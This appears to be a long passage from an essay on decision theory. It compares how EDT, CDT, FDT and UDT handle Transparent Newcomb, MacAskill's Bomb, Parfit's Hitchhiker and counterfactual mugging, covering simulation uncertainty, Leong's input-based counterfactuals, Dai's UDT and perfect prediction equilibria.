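EDT can also avoid dividing by zero without giving the predictor a chance of error. If a point on the Earth's surface is picked at random, with every location equally likely, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero. Yet if it does lie there, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. Some philosophers therefore take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz cites many people, including Alan Hájek, who deny that an act with probability zero must have an undefined value. He also doesn't see why an act with an undefined value should rank below every act with a defined one.

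In Transparent Newcomb, EDT's recommendation depends on how strictly we understand "perfect". Suppose a wrong prediction has probability zero but isn't a contradiction. Then if Box B is full and you take both boxes, the predictor has made a mistake and you get $1,001,000. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing, as it does at every error rate above zero.

If the problem's description makes a wrong prediction impossible, this method doesn't help. In Karl Popper's system, the best-known theory of this kind, every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction, so the principle of explosion applies to probabilities too. You would be certain to leave with $1,001,000 and also certain to leave with nothing.

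### Bomb

With transparent boxes, a one-boxer who sees the million gives up at most $1,000. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with higher stakes. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. You read in a note that she predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your acts again.

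CDT and EDT both recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left because, if your decision procedure led to Left, it would also have done so in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. MacAskill says this breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best result if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act would bring.

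His argument requires a fallible predictor. If she were perfect, nobody who would take Left on seeing a bomb could see one, so FDT's advice would never hurt anyone. Because she has a tiny error rate, a follower of FDT can see a bomb, take Left, and burn.

The wording of the prediction matters here too. A sensible person takes Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. If the simulation doesn't show the bomb, such a person makes either forecast come true, as in Neal's example, and may never need to pay the $100 or risk the fire. The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and by applying the error rate to that situation. This also stops you from reasoning that she is only accurate about people unlike you.

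In this version, someone who would take Right on seeing the bomb almost always sees it and pays $100, while someone who would take Left almost always finds the Left box empty and pays nothing. The person who would take Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, so taking Left is the better policy, judged in advance, unless you would pay more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid that death.

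FDT's defenders rely on this calculation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* traces much of the criticism to a failure to account for the link between agent and predictor. Another defender compares MacAskill to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

The comparison with gambling leaves out the hardest part of the case. The gambler's bet is over when they learn the result, but when you read the note, you haven't touched either box and can still walk away for $100. Taking Left would be like losing a bet, being able to escape the debt without consequences, and giving up your life to settle it anyway. The calculation supports taking Left only if you judge the choice before reading the note.

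Guaranteed Payoffs isn't neutral either, because it requires you to judge only from what you now know. It also requires a hitchhiker who has reached town to keep his money. With Leong's first driver, a person who follows that rule dies in the desert 9,999 times out of 10,000, while a person who takes Left burns once in a trillion trillion times. MacAskill can reply that the hitchhiker left in the desert made no mistake, since he never got to choose whether to pay, whereas the person who takes Left does choose and knows exactly what will happen.

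## Treating the agent as possibly simulated

MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies only if you are certain what situation you are in. If the predictor works by simulating you, you might not be certain. A good simulation of you would also see a bomb in Left, or a million dollars in Box B, and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real person.

People use this idea in two ways that are easy to confuse. Leong describes the two-boxer from the outside. The predictor simulates her seeing a full Box B, and the real Box B is empty when she gets to it. Others take the agent's point of view. She doesn't know whether she is the real person or the simulation, so she considers what her choice would lead to in each case.

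### The view from outside

An observer outside the universe, with a complete description of it, could distinguish what happened to the person from what happened to the simulation. Leong adopts this observer's position and doesn't claim that the agent could tell the difference. He only wants a possible world for the two-boxer to be in, and he gets one by weakening Observation to "seen or simulated".

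The commenter who wrote a short program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome was imagining the same kind of world. Such a program needs only three steps.

1. The predictor runs the agent's code on a full Box B and notes what it takes.
2. The predictor fills the real Box B if the code took that box alone, and otherwise leaves it empty.
3. The agent's code runs again on the real Box B, and the agent keeps whatever it takes.

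Code that always takes both boxes does so in the first step, then gets $1,000 because the real Box B is empty. This involves no contradiction. The commenter said that the program contained all the premises, and asked Leong which one he rejected.

Leong didn't call the program incorrect, but he thought it formalised a reinterpreted problem, because the test run is the only time its two-boxer takes both boxes while Box B is full. The commenter eventually decided that the two of them didn't disagree, since Leong was trying to justify an approach that other people already used. Leong edited his post because of the exchange.

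Considering the problem from outside gives a follower of CDT no reason to change her mind. If she is sure that she is the real person and that the box in front of her is full, she will still take both boxes.

### Weighing both possibilities

A CDT agent may change her mind if she isn't sure whether she is real or simulated. Suppose you are such an agent and see a full Box B in Transparent Newcomb. You know that the predictor runs one simulation, and you believe with probability *p* that you are the simulation. You want the real person to get as much money as possible, and you expect them to take both boxes if Box B is empty.

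| Who you are | Real person's money if you one-box | Real person's money if you two-box | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation | $1,000,000, because the predictor fills Box B | $1,000, because the predictor leaves Box B empty | $999,000 |
| The real person | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |

One-boxing has the better expected effects when

*p* × $999,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,

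which is true when *p* is above 0.001. To take both boxes, you would have to be at least 99.9% sure that you were real. At even odds, one-boxing is ahead by $499,000. In Parfit's Hitchhiker the threshold is lower still, at 0.00005, because paying costs only 50.

If you are the simulation, you choose before the predictor fills the real Box B, so your choice can affect what goes into it without backward causation.

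The table still includes a case that a perfect predictor rules out, in which a real person takes both boxes when Box B is full and gets $1,001,000. The calculation outweighs this payoff, but it doesn't remove it. Using $1,001,000 as the payoff also amounts to relaxing Accuracy in the case where you are real. If we relaxed Observation there instead, one-boxing would be better in both rows. But if a contradiction really implies everything, we could just as well write $5,000,000, and the threshold would rise to about 0.8.

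EDT avoids this difficulty. If you would take both boxes on seeing a full Box B, you will see a full Box B only in the simulation. Conditional on two-boxing, then, you are certain to be the simulation, and the real person gets $1,000. Conditional on one-boxing, the real person gets $1,000,000, whether you are real or simulated. So if you follow EDT and are still unsure what you will do, you prefer to one-box. You don't have to divide by zero, because a simulated person can take both boxes after seeing a simulated full Box B.

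### How the argument developed

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal thought philosophers had overlooked the question of how the predictor is so accurate. The only plausible way he could see was to measure a person's brain and simulate their thoughts. He also assumed functionalism about consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. On these assumptions, you can't know that you aren't the simulation. Neal says he had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected.

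Nozick argues that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise you to take both, so you should take both even though your friend can't tell you. Neal replies that if you are the simulation, your friend may not be there, and if your friend is there and understands the situation, they will advise you to take one box. This reply matters more when Box B is transparent, because you can then see what the friend would have seen, but since you might be the simulation, seeing a full box doesn't tell you that the real box is full.

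The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had published the same solution in November 2005, in his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines a chooser whose mind wanders to her childhood summer camp, Camp Kirkville, where a counsellor called Andrew told her off for hiding candy bars. She counts 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this, the predictor would have to know about the camp. Aaronson concludes that predicting the choice is as hard as predicting anything else about her, so a predictor that succeeds must contain a copy of her.

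Both writers discuss the opaque problem, as does Neal in his 2026 paper. Neal gives a credence of one half to being real and one half to being the simulation. One-boxing costs the real person $1,000 if you are real and gains them $1,000,000 if you are the simulation, so its expected advantage under CDT is $499,500. The gain is $1,000,000 instead of $999,000 because a real person who can't see into Box B takes the same boxes whether it is full or empty.

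EDT gives an advantage of $999,000 × *R*, where *R* is the predictor's accuracy. At near-perfect accuracy this is twice the CDT figure, which looks odd. Neal explains that there are two of you in the situation, so if both take one box, the total benefit is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000.

Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that anyone who simulates us to predict our actions has to leave us uncertain about which observer we are, because a simulation that knew it was a simulation would be useless for prediction. This anthropic uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", since an agent that doesn't know which observer it is has to reason more impartially.

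Treating yourself as possibly simulated makes CDT more updateless, but CDT still doesn't always agree with UDT. Suppose a full Box B holds $1,500 instead of a million. Judged in advance, taking only Box B is still better, because it brings $1,500 instead of $1,000. But if your credence that you are the simulation is one half, CDT recommends taking both boxes, because one-boxing gains only $500 if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you are real. If you then became a two-boxer, you would see a full Box B only in simulations, which would be a reason to switch back to one-boxing. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study generalisations of the simulation argument and ask whether changing how agents assign such credences can make CDT agree with the policy that is best in advance.

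Bomb shows a similar gap between CDT and UDT. Suppose the predictor simulates you seeing the bomb, and you are sure that you would take Right. You would see the bomb once as the simulation and once as the real person, so taking Left would give you even odds of saving $100 or burning to death. CDT would still recommend Right, while UDT recommends Left. Someone already sure of taking Left could reason differently, because they would almost never see a real bomb.

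### What the simulation sees

Dawn Drescher wanted to know whether a follower of EDT could one-box in the transparent problem without adopting UDT. One idea was for the agent to commit before seeing the boxes by putting $1,001 in escrow, which it gets back only if it takes one box. But with a perfect predictor, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 with or without the escrow, so a short-sighted follower of EDT has no reason to pay even a small fee for it. An agent that expects to take both boxes anyway would see the escrow as a loss.

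Drescher found uncertainty about being simulated more promising, and compared several ways the predictor might run its simulations. In each, the predictor tries to match Box B to what you will actually do, filling it if you will one-box and leaving it empty if you will two-box. It can show the simulation a full box, an empty box or each in turn. It can also start with one and show the other only if the simulation's choice doesn't match the first. If the simulations don't determine what to put in the box, the predictor uses some default. The table gives the real contents of Box B under each scheme.

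| What you would take | Shows full only | Shows empty only | Shows both | Starts with full | Starts with empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Box B alone | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Always both boxes | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Box B alone if full, both if empty | Full | Empty | Default | Full | Empty |
| Both if full, Box B alone if empty | Empty | Full | Default | Default | Default |

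People who always do the same thing get the same result under every scheme. No contents can match the defiant agent in the last row, while either contents would match the person in the third row.

The scheme that shows the simulation only an empty box undermines the simulation argument. A follower of CDT who sees a full Box B knows she is real, so she takes both boxes. If she sees an empty one, she might be the simulation, so she takes only Box B because that could lead the predictor to fill it. This makes her the defiant agent, and she leaves with $1,001,000. The predictor wrongly expected her to take only Box B, so a perfect predictor couldn't rely on this test. Under the Rule used here, the predictor would show the simulation a full box, because the Rule concerns what you would do on seeing one.

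When the predictor simulates the agent once with a full box and once with an empty one, there are two simulations and one real person, and Drescher puts the credence in being simulated at two thirds. The figure is less clear if the predictor stops once a choice matches the box shown and the agent doesn't know which box it started with. For an agent who always takes one box, starting with a full box requires one simulation and starting with an empty box requires two.

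Two rules from anthropic reasoning then give different credences. The self-indication assumption treats your existence as evidence that there are more observers, so all five positions count equally and the credence is 3/5. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random member of whatever group exists, so each starting point gets half the total weight and the credence is 7/12.

These figures include simulations that see an empty box. Once you see that Box B is full, you can rule those out, which leaves a consistent one-boxer with a credence of one half. These numbers are all far above 0.001, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Drescher was less sure whether followers of CDT and EDT would recognise that they make the same recommendation at every stage, simulated or real.

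### Counting simulations

Adding simulations makes it more likely that you are one of them, but it can also reduce the effect of your choice, so it does not always strengthen the case for one-boxing. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations of a person facing an opaque box and goes by the majority. Your credence in being simulated rises to 3/4, but your choice changes the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree with each other.

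Suppose each version of you takes one box with probability *r*. The other two split with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), so the expected advantage of one-boxing is

(3/4) × 2*r*(1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000.

If you are sure that the others will take one box, *r* is 1 and the advantage is −$250, so you would rather take both. Neal finds that the best plan is to choose at random, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. On average the real person then gets $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than by always taking one box. The formula is also negative when *r* is 0, so a follower of CDT who expects every copy to take both boxes will take both too, and the real person gets $1,000.

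Counting copies carelessly can also make you lose money. Forum users discuss this using counterfactual mugging, a problem in which Omega tosses a fair coin. Omega asks you for money on heads, and on tails it pays you only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a CDT agent may agree to pay, because she might be the simulation that Omega runs after tails.

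A commenter changes the sums so that Omega asks for $101 and gives only $100, and supposes that Omega runs two simulations after tails. People who pay then lose 50 cents per game on average. But your credence in being simulated would be 2/3, and 2 × $100 is more than 1 × $101, so it seems you should pay. The reply is that the two simulations can't each be solely responsible for the same $100. If each gets credit for half of it, paying gains 2 × $50 against a cost of $101, so you refuse.

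The number of simulations can also be unclear. Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, would create two conscious beings or one. If it would create two, your credence that you are real would depend on whether the predictor's computer runs each operation twice.

### Whether the predictor has to simulate you

The argument fails if the predictor can work out your choice without creating anyone you might be. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, not your inner feelings, and that this might require predicting only a small part of your brain. Aaronson answered that you could base your choice on any feeling or memory you liked, so the predictor has to account for all of them. Another commenter doubted this, because people have limited computational ability and can't base a choice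 on anything they like.

The first commenter also imagined that Aaronson's solution became famous. The predictor could then check whether you knew the solution and accepted it, without simulating you. You could be sure that you were real, and taking both boxes would look better again. This is a good objection to the claim that prediction always takes a full copy, because a person who has read the argument and agrees with it is easy to predict.

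One defender of FDT makes a similar distinction between you and your decision procedure. A predictor might easily foresee that you will take one box, even if it can't foresee what you would draw on a blank sheet of paper. Such a predictor runs your decision procedure without simulating you, with all your memories and sensations. FDT needs only the decision procedure, so it recommends one-boxing whether or not the predictor creates a conscious copy, whereas the CDT argument needs a copy that you could mistake yourself for.

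Neal thinks anyone who wants to treat the problem as a paradox must suggest how such accurate prediction could work without simulation or backward causation. By 2026 he had also considered that a simulation might behave exactly like you without being conscious. You would then know that you weren't the simulation, and he would take both boxes. He doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly, because quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy, though Neal isn't sure the right choice would be the same for it as for a human.

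Because the threshold is low, these doubts weaken the argument less than they seem to. Suppose you think there is a one in ten chance that the predictor simulates people in detail, and a one in ten chance that such a simulation would have experiences like yours. If both are true, you are as likely to be the simulation as the real person. Your credence in being simulated is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is five times the threshold. But someone who knows that the predictor works by proving theorems about source code, or by reading a list of published one-boxers, has no such credence.

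It is also not enough to think that you are in some simulation or other. A forum user imagined an Omega that plays counterfactual mugging without making a conscious simulation, and a friend called Bill who simulates you being asked for the money whenever the coin lands tails. The person defending the simulation argument said he would still refuse to pay, because Bill's copy has no influence on Omega. The reply was that if Omega is perfect, you know for certain that the prize depends on whether you pay, and the missing causal link no longer matters. A follower of CDT would reject that reply, so the simulation argument helps her only when the simulation's choice causes the prediction.

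### Whether a simulation would be you

Leong thinks people who say the agent could actually be in the simulation are confused. An accurate simulation only has to make the same choices as the agent in decision problems. It could even be irrational, with the opposite goals, and make mistakes that happen to produce those choices.

A commenter thinks the agent with opposite goals is a perverse way to describe something simple, like calling a ball an inside-out ball with its surface in the wrong place. More importantly, the commenter says there is no general way to distinguish you from a simulation of you. Someone could replace your neurons one at a time with tiny machines, gradually move the result into software, and then simplify the software until they were proving theorems about it instead of running it. There is no step at which you stop and a simulation begins.

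Leong replies that if he promises you a CD signed by Michael Jackson and forges the signature himself, he has lied to you, even if the forgery matches a real signature atom for atom. An observer outside the universe could see who signed it. The commenter accepts that people can't always tell whether they are in a simulation, but says the point was that decision theory can't have separate rules for you and for simulations of you if no sharp line divides them, just as it can't have separate rules for dogs when some animals are borderline dogs. The commenter says anyone who wants separate rules should propose a cut-off or a scale.

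Leong then clarifies that he objects only to assuming that every simulation of you is you. He is more open to some of them being you, and he thinks a fuzzy boundary is compatible with that. Another commenter says that when the predictor is perfect, the simulation is "pretty much just you". Leong would rather treat you and the simulation as separate at first and then justify calling the simulation "you".

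His objection is stronger against the agent's uncertainty than against the view from outside. To place a two-boxer in front of an empty box, the predictor only needs something that chooses as she would. She can wonder whether she is that thing only if it also has thoughts and experiences like hers. Still, the CD doesn't show that she can dismiss the possibility. The forgery is a fake because of its history, and a person in front of the boxes can't inspect her own history from outside the universe. The gradual replacement of neurons suggests there are borderline cases, but with a threshold of 0.001, she doesn't need to settle them to decide against two-boxing.

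### Whether a simulation would care

Even if you might be the simulation, you may not care what happens to the real person. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the simulation chooses, so a selfish simulation gains nothing from either choice. Neal accepts that an agent with these preferences should decide as if it were real. In the transparent problem, a selfish follower of CDT then compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, so the answer again depends on the impossible combination.

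Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, because the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and it is never sure that it isn't the real person. He also doubts that it is coherent to be selfish in this way. People change from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about "me", and not about someone very similar, would have no reason to care about their own future self.

Some people seem to have preferences like this. One forum user wouldn't agree to be thrown into the sun, even if a perfect simulation replaced him, because the continuity of his life matters to him. The commenter who denies a sharp line between you and a simulation grants that an agent could coherently care only about copies of itself that run in biological brains. These preferences don't look like mistakes, so Neal's argument seems too strong.

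The simulation argument doesn't require much sympathy, however. Neal noted in 2006 that you might have meant to give the money to charity all along, in which case it doesn't matter who you are. Aaronson stipulates that your goal is to maximise what the real person earns. That is a reasonable reading of a problem about money, but it is an extra assumption. People usually leave it out when they state the problem because they assume the chooser is also the person who gets the money.

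In Retro Blackmail, an AI system that follows CDT and cares about the real system's money would refuse to pay if its credence in being the researcher's simulation were above one third. Refusing would save $100 million if it were the simulation and cost an extra $50 million if it were real.

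## Asking how the agent would respond to an input

The simulation argument requires the predictor to create someone you could mistake yourself for. Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* relies instead on how you would respond to certain inputs, which is simpler. A driver who predicts perfectly never takes a refuser to town. But if the refuser's eyes and ears gave him the same signals as someone arriving in town, he would still respond in some way.

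Leong therefore distinguishes a situation from an input, meaning the data that represent a situation to an agent. Suppose a faulty sensor sends a thermostat a reading of −400°C, which is below absolute zero. No room can be that cold, so it makes little sense to ask what the thermostat would do in one. But we can easily find out how it responds to the reading, presumably by turning on the heating. As *A Short Note on UDT* points out, an agent must respond somehow to any input, even if its response is to do nothing or crash.

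Inputs also distinguish between logically equivalent cases, such as a refuser in town and a two-boxer in front of a full box. The two inputs contain quite different data, and an agent can respond differently to each.

### A model of the hitchhiker

Leong uses the distinction to build a formal model of Parfit's Hitchhiker, in five steps.

1. Describe each world the hitchhiker might be in, leaving out how he makes decisions. Leong calls these descriptions "world models with holes". In world 1, he has just met the driver in the desert. In world 2, she has predicted that he will pay, and he is in town. In world 3, she has predicted that he won't pay, and he is still in the desert with a loss of 1,000,000.
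2. Write down what he would observe in each world. The three sequences are "desert", "desert, then town" and "desert, then desert". Each also includes the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told him them.
3. Choose a fixed function, *f*, that turns each sequence of observations into the number of the world it represents. "Desert, then town" becomes 2.
4. Represent the hitchhiker's way of deciding as an algorithm, *d*, that takes a number and returns an act. A payer's algorithm returns "pay" for 2, and a refuser's returns "don't pay".
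5. Define what a hitchhiker would do in town as *d*(2), the act his algorithm returns for the number 2. A perfect driver always predicts this act correctly.

Using numbers as inputs avoids the contradiction. The description of world 2 leaves out the hitchhiker, and adding one who refuses to pay makes it inconsistent, because the driver, a perfect predictor, has predicted that he will pay. An algorithm that needed a complete, consistent world as its input would have none to work with. But any algorithm can return an act for the number 2, whether or not that algorithm could exist in the world that 2 stands for.

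For a payer, *d*(2) is what he does in town. For a refuser, *d*(2) replaces a question that had no answer, because the driver predicts that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert.

This also rules out the driver who always predicts refusal. She is wrong about every payer, because a payer's algorithm returns "pay" for input 2. A refuser's "I commit to not paying in town" also has a clear meaning. It is a commitment to respond in a certain way to certain data, and he can make it even though he will never receive them.

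The definition requires care about which data the driver has in mind, because several sequences of observations might lead to the same world. For example, a hitchhiker might pay if he arrived by day but not by night. Leong therefore includes such details in the description of the world, even if they seem irrelevant to the decision.

This approach also requires the hitchhiker's fate to depend on how he would respond. A driver might instead rescue only people running a particular piece of source code, whatever that code does. Whether an agent could be in town would then depend on its source code, not on its responses. *A Short Note on UDT* says that UDT isn't designed for such problems.

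### What UDT already contained

Leong later updated his post to say that UDT already used something very similar. Wei Dai, who devised UDT, set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You know your own source code, S, and receive a string of data, X, that contains all your memories and sensory information. You have to choose an output, Y.

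Choosing output Y settles what S returns for input X wherever anything computes it. You therefore look for every place in the world where that happens, work out what would follow from each possible output, and return the output with the best consequences. Dai assumes you have a "mathematical intuition" for estimating how likely each course of events is, given your output, but he doesn't specify how it would work.

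His first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a short computer program. The AI starts with $100, and the program tosses a coin. On heads, it gives S the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S agrees to pay. On tails, it adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S would pay when given the input "heads". S's response to that input is defined even though the AI hasn't seen heads. If Omega is always right, an AI that would pay on heads ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse always ends with $100.

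In the transparent problem, a two-boxer could never see a full Box B, whereas any AI could see the coin land heads. The predictor can still ask the same kind of question, which is what S would return for the input "full". If S returns "both boxes", the predictor leaves Box B empty. UDT can therefore evaluate two-boxing without supposing that a two-boxer sees a full box.

Leong thinks it is easy to miss how much depends on UDT's mapping inputs, rather than situations, to outputs. He credits his version with making explicit that the map includes inputs the agent could never receive without contradiction, and that UDT's predictors predict responses to inputs. His function *f* also does less than Dai's mathematical intuition, since it only identifies which world an input represents and doesn't estimate what will happen there.

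### From single acts to policies

The first version of UDT chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai published a correction in February 2010 because an agent that works this way can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of a program receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one outputs A and the other outputs B. Each copy's best letter depends on what the other copy outputs, so both may settle on A and lose. At least one reader thought the original version could already handle this game.

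In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent sets its input aside and first compares whole policies. "A for 1 and B for 2" wins the prize, and so does the reverse. Because the copies run the same code, they choose the same winning policy, and each then looks up its own input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the value of a policy π:

EU(π) = Σ M(π, E) × U(E)

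The sum covers every possible course of events, E. M(π, E) is the probability the mathematical intuition assigns to E if the agent follows π, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and returns the output that policy specifies for the input received. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers the best policy never has to repeat the calculation.

The difference between the versions is easy to overlook. In the discussion of *UDT1.01*, a later forum post, a reader says they thought UDT by definition computed the best policy in advance. Dai replies that only the corrected version does, though he had often described the first version as if it did too. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* says that a follower of UDT should act as if they had made every commitment they would have wanted to make, without having to consider them all beforehand.

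### Which perfect predictors can exist

Transparent Newcomb has two inputs, "full" and "empty", and two acts, so there are four policies. Under the standard rule, the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what you would do on seeing it full, while under a rival rule it decides based on what you actually do.

| If Box B is full, you take | If Box B is empty, you take | Standard rule | Rule based on your actual act |
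|---|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | Box B alone | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000 |
| Box B alone | Both boxes | Full, $1,000,000 | Full, $1,000,000, or empty, $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Box B alone | Empty, $0 | No consistent outcome |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty, $1,000 | Empty, $1,000 |

We can work out the last column by supposing that Box B is full, seeing what the policy does, and checking whether the rule would then have filled the box. We then do the same for an empty box.

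The two rules correspond to different equations. Let *c* be the contents of Box B, and let π(*c*) be what you take when you see them. Let fill(Box B alone) be "full" and fill(both boxes) be "empty".

- Standard rule: *c* = fill(π(full))
- Rule based on your actual act: *c* = fill(π(*c*))

The first equation gives *c* directly. In the second, *c* is on both sides, so the predictor has to find contents that lead you to act in the way that justifies them. This means *c* must be a fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged. A function can have one fixed point, several or none, which is why the last column varies while every policy has exactly one outcome under the standard rule.

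The second equation has no solution for the defiant agent, and more computing power wouldn't help. A predictor that reveals its forecast through Box B therefore can't correctly predict what every possible agent will actually do. It could refuse to play with defiant agents, or make the box opaque. With an opaque box, you would receive the same input whatever the box contained, so the right-hand side of the equation wouldn't depend on *c*, and there would always be exactly one solution.

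A predictor that follows the standard rule can handle all four policies if it can find out how you would respond to a full box. It may not be able to if you are an arbitrary computer program, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce an answer. A time limit solves this problem, because the predictor can count a failure to answer by the deadline as a response.

Some rules need an extra clause for agents like the defiant one. One example is the predictor that cooks the dinner it predicts you will eat. The commenter who imagined it notes, on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, that the problem is incomplete until we say what happens if you would eat nothing. One solution is for the predictor to serve nothing, which makes no prediction false because you have no dinner to refuse. Leaving Box B empty doesn't help, since the defiant agent still has a choice to make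 and makes the one for which the box should be full.

As Neal noticed, a person who takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty causes the opposite difficulty, because either forecast would come true. Calling the predictor perfect therefore doesn't determine what it does. The same is true of a driver who decides whether to give a hitchhiker a ride by predicting whether he will actually pay her. Someone who would pay on reaching town doesn't pay if she leaves him in the desert, so she could be right about every hitchhiker by leaving them all to die.

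The rule also affects which policy is best. Under the standard rule, the first two policies in the table do equally well. If the predictor goes by your actual act, only the first, which is to leave the $1,000 behind even if Box B is empty, guarantees the million. If you follow that policy, you never see an empty box, because the predictor would have been wrong about you if it had left the box empty.

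### Fixed points in game theory

Game theorists have used fixed points to work out what happens when players predict each other perfectly. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) distinguishes a predictor who is right from one who would have been right whatever the player chose. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree that the prediction is correct, but the one-boxer thinks it would also have been correct if they had chosen differently, while the two-boxer thinks it would then have been wrong.

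One of the paper's examples is a game about trust that resembles Parfit's Hitchhiker, with Peter as the driver and Mary as the hitchhiker. Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he does, she decides whether to cooperate or take advantage of him.

| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter doesn't trust Mary | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts Mary, and she cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts Mary, and she takes advantage | −1 | 2 |

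The usual method, backward induction, starts from the last move. Mary would rather have 2 than 1, so she would take advantage. Peter expects this and doesn't trust her, and both get 0.

Fourny and colleagues instead assume that both players know the outcome in advance, and look for an outcome that could still happen if they knew it.

1. Suppose the players foresee that Mary will take advantage of Peter. He would get −1, so he declines to trust her and gets 0. The outcome they foresaw doesn't happen, so they couldn't have foreseen it correctly. Strike it out.
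2. Peter can now get 0 by not trusting Mary or 1 by trusting her, so he trusts her.
3. The only remaining outcome is the one in which Mary cooperates, so she does, and both get 1.

The paper compares the outcome eliminated in the first step to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents his own birth, because foreseeing that outcome would prevent it. Mutual cooperation is a fixed point because foreseeing it leads both players to bring it about.

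The first step uses Peter's refusal to trust Mary to strike out an outcome, although he never actually refuses. Fourny and colleagues defend this as ordinary proof by contradiction. A supposition that leads to a contradiction is false, but the intermediate steps needn't be true.

They prove that every finite game of this kind has exactly one such equilibrium, provided that players see all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance, and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players. When players can't see each other's moves, such an equilibrium may not exist. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), games that list only each player's strategies have at most one equilibrium of this type, and some have none. Likewise, there is no consistent outcome when a predictor of actual acts faces the defiant agent.

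Unlike UDT, this theory doesn't specify how an agent would respond to an input it never receives. Fourny and colleagues define no strategies for positions that the players don't reach, and don't assume that players would be rational there. They see this as an advantage over backward induction, which assumes rational play even at positions that rational players would never reach. They discuss a game in which two players take turns either taking a growing pot of money or leaving it. Philip Reny showed in 1992 that common knowledge of rationality is contradictory at every position off the path that backward induction predicts.

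The drawback of leaving these responses out is that Mary's preferences don't affect the solution to the trust game. Only Peter's payoffs matter in the first two steps, and by the third Mary has one option left. She would still have to cooperate even if she lost 5 by doing so. In Retro Blackmail, the same procedure eliminates refusal because the researcher would rather make no demand than have one refused. The researcher therefore makes the demand, and the system pays. A system that compares its own policies would refuse and never receive the demand.

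### Whether we can do without impossible situations

A commenter on both of Leong's posts about inputs thinks Leong dismisses impossible situations too quickly. In the commenter's view, people usually treat the desert and the town as separate settings that we can describe regardless of what anyone decides in them. We can then imagine a hitchhiker in town who remembers that the driver expected him to refuse to pay and didn't take him there. The story is impossible, but the hitchhiker in it still decides whether to pay, and he may decide to do so.

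An agent using FDT or UDT looks for every place where its decision makes a difference, and the commenter argues that it has to look in impossible situations too. Such a situation must therefore be "real enough" to find the agent in it. The commenter also warns that agents can't always tell whether their situation is possible. An agent that always assumed its situation was possible would sometimes be wrong, and the mistake could lead to a worse outcome if a predictor elsewhere based its actions on what the agent would do in the impossible situation.

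The commenter also complains that Leong turns observations into mere labels for looking up acts in a policy. This seems to discard what observations tell us about the world, and makes it hard to discuss how much the situations they represent matter morally. Leong replies that he uses observations as labels only for agents who couldn't be in the situation. The label isn't arbitrary, he says, because an agent who could be there would understand the same observations as describing the situation.

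This is a good reply for the hitchhiker. The input "desert, then town" represents being in town because an agent who pays and receives that input really is in town. The reply helps less when no agent could be in the situation. Leong considers extending his method to the question "What if the 1000th digit of π were even?" If the digit is odd, nobody can correctly observe that it is even. We could still ask how someone would respond to being told that it is even, but Leong admits that this gives few hints about how to solve such problems in general.

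The commenter prefers to remove every instance of the agent from the world, including those inside predictors, and then fill the gaps with each possible policy in turn. A perfect predictor causes no special difficulty, because its calculation is just another gap to fill. No contradiction arises either, because the world no longer contains an agent whose nature could conflict with the policy.

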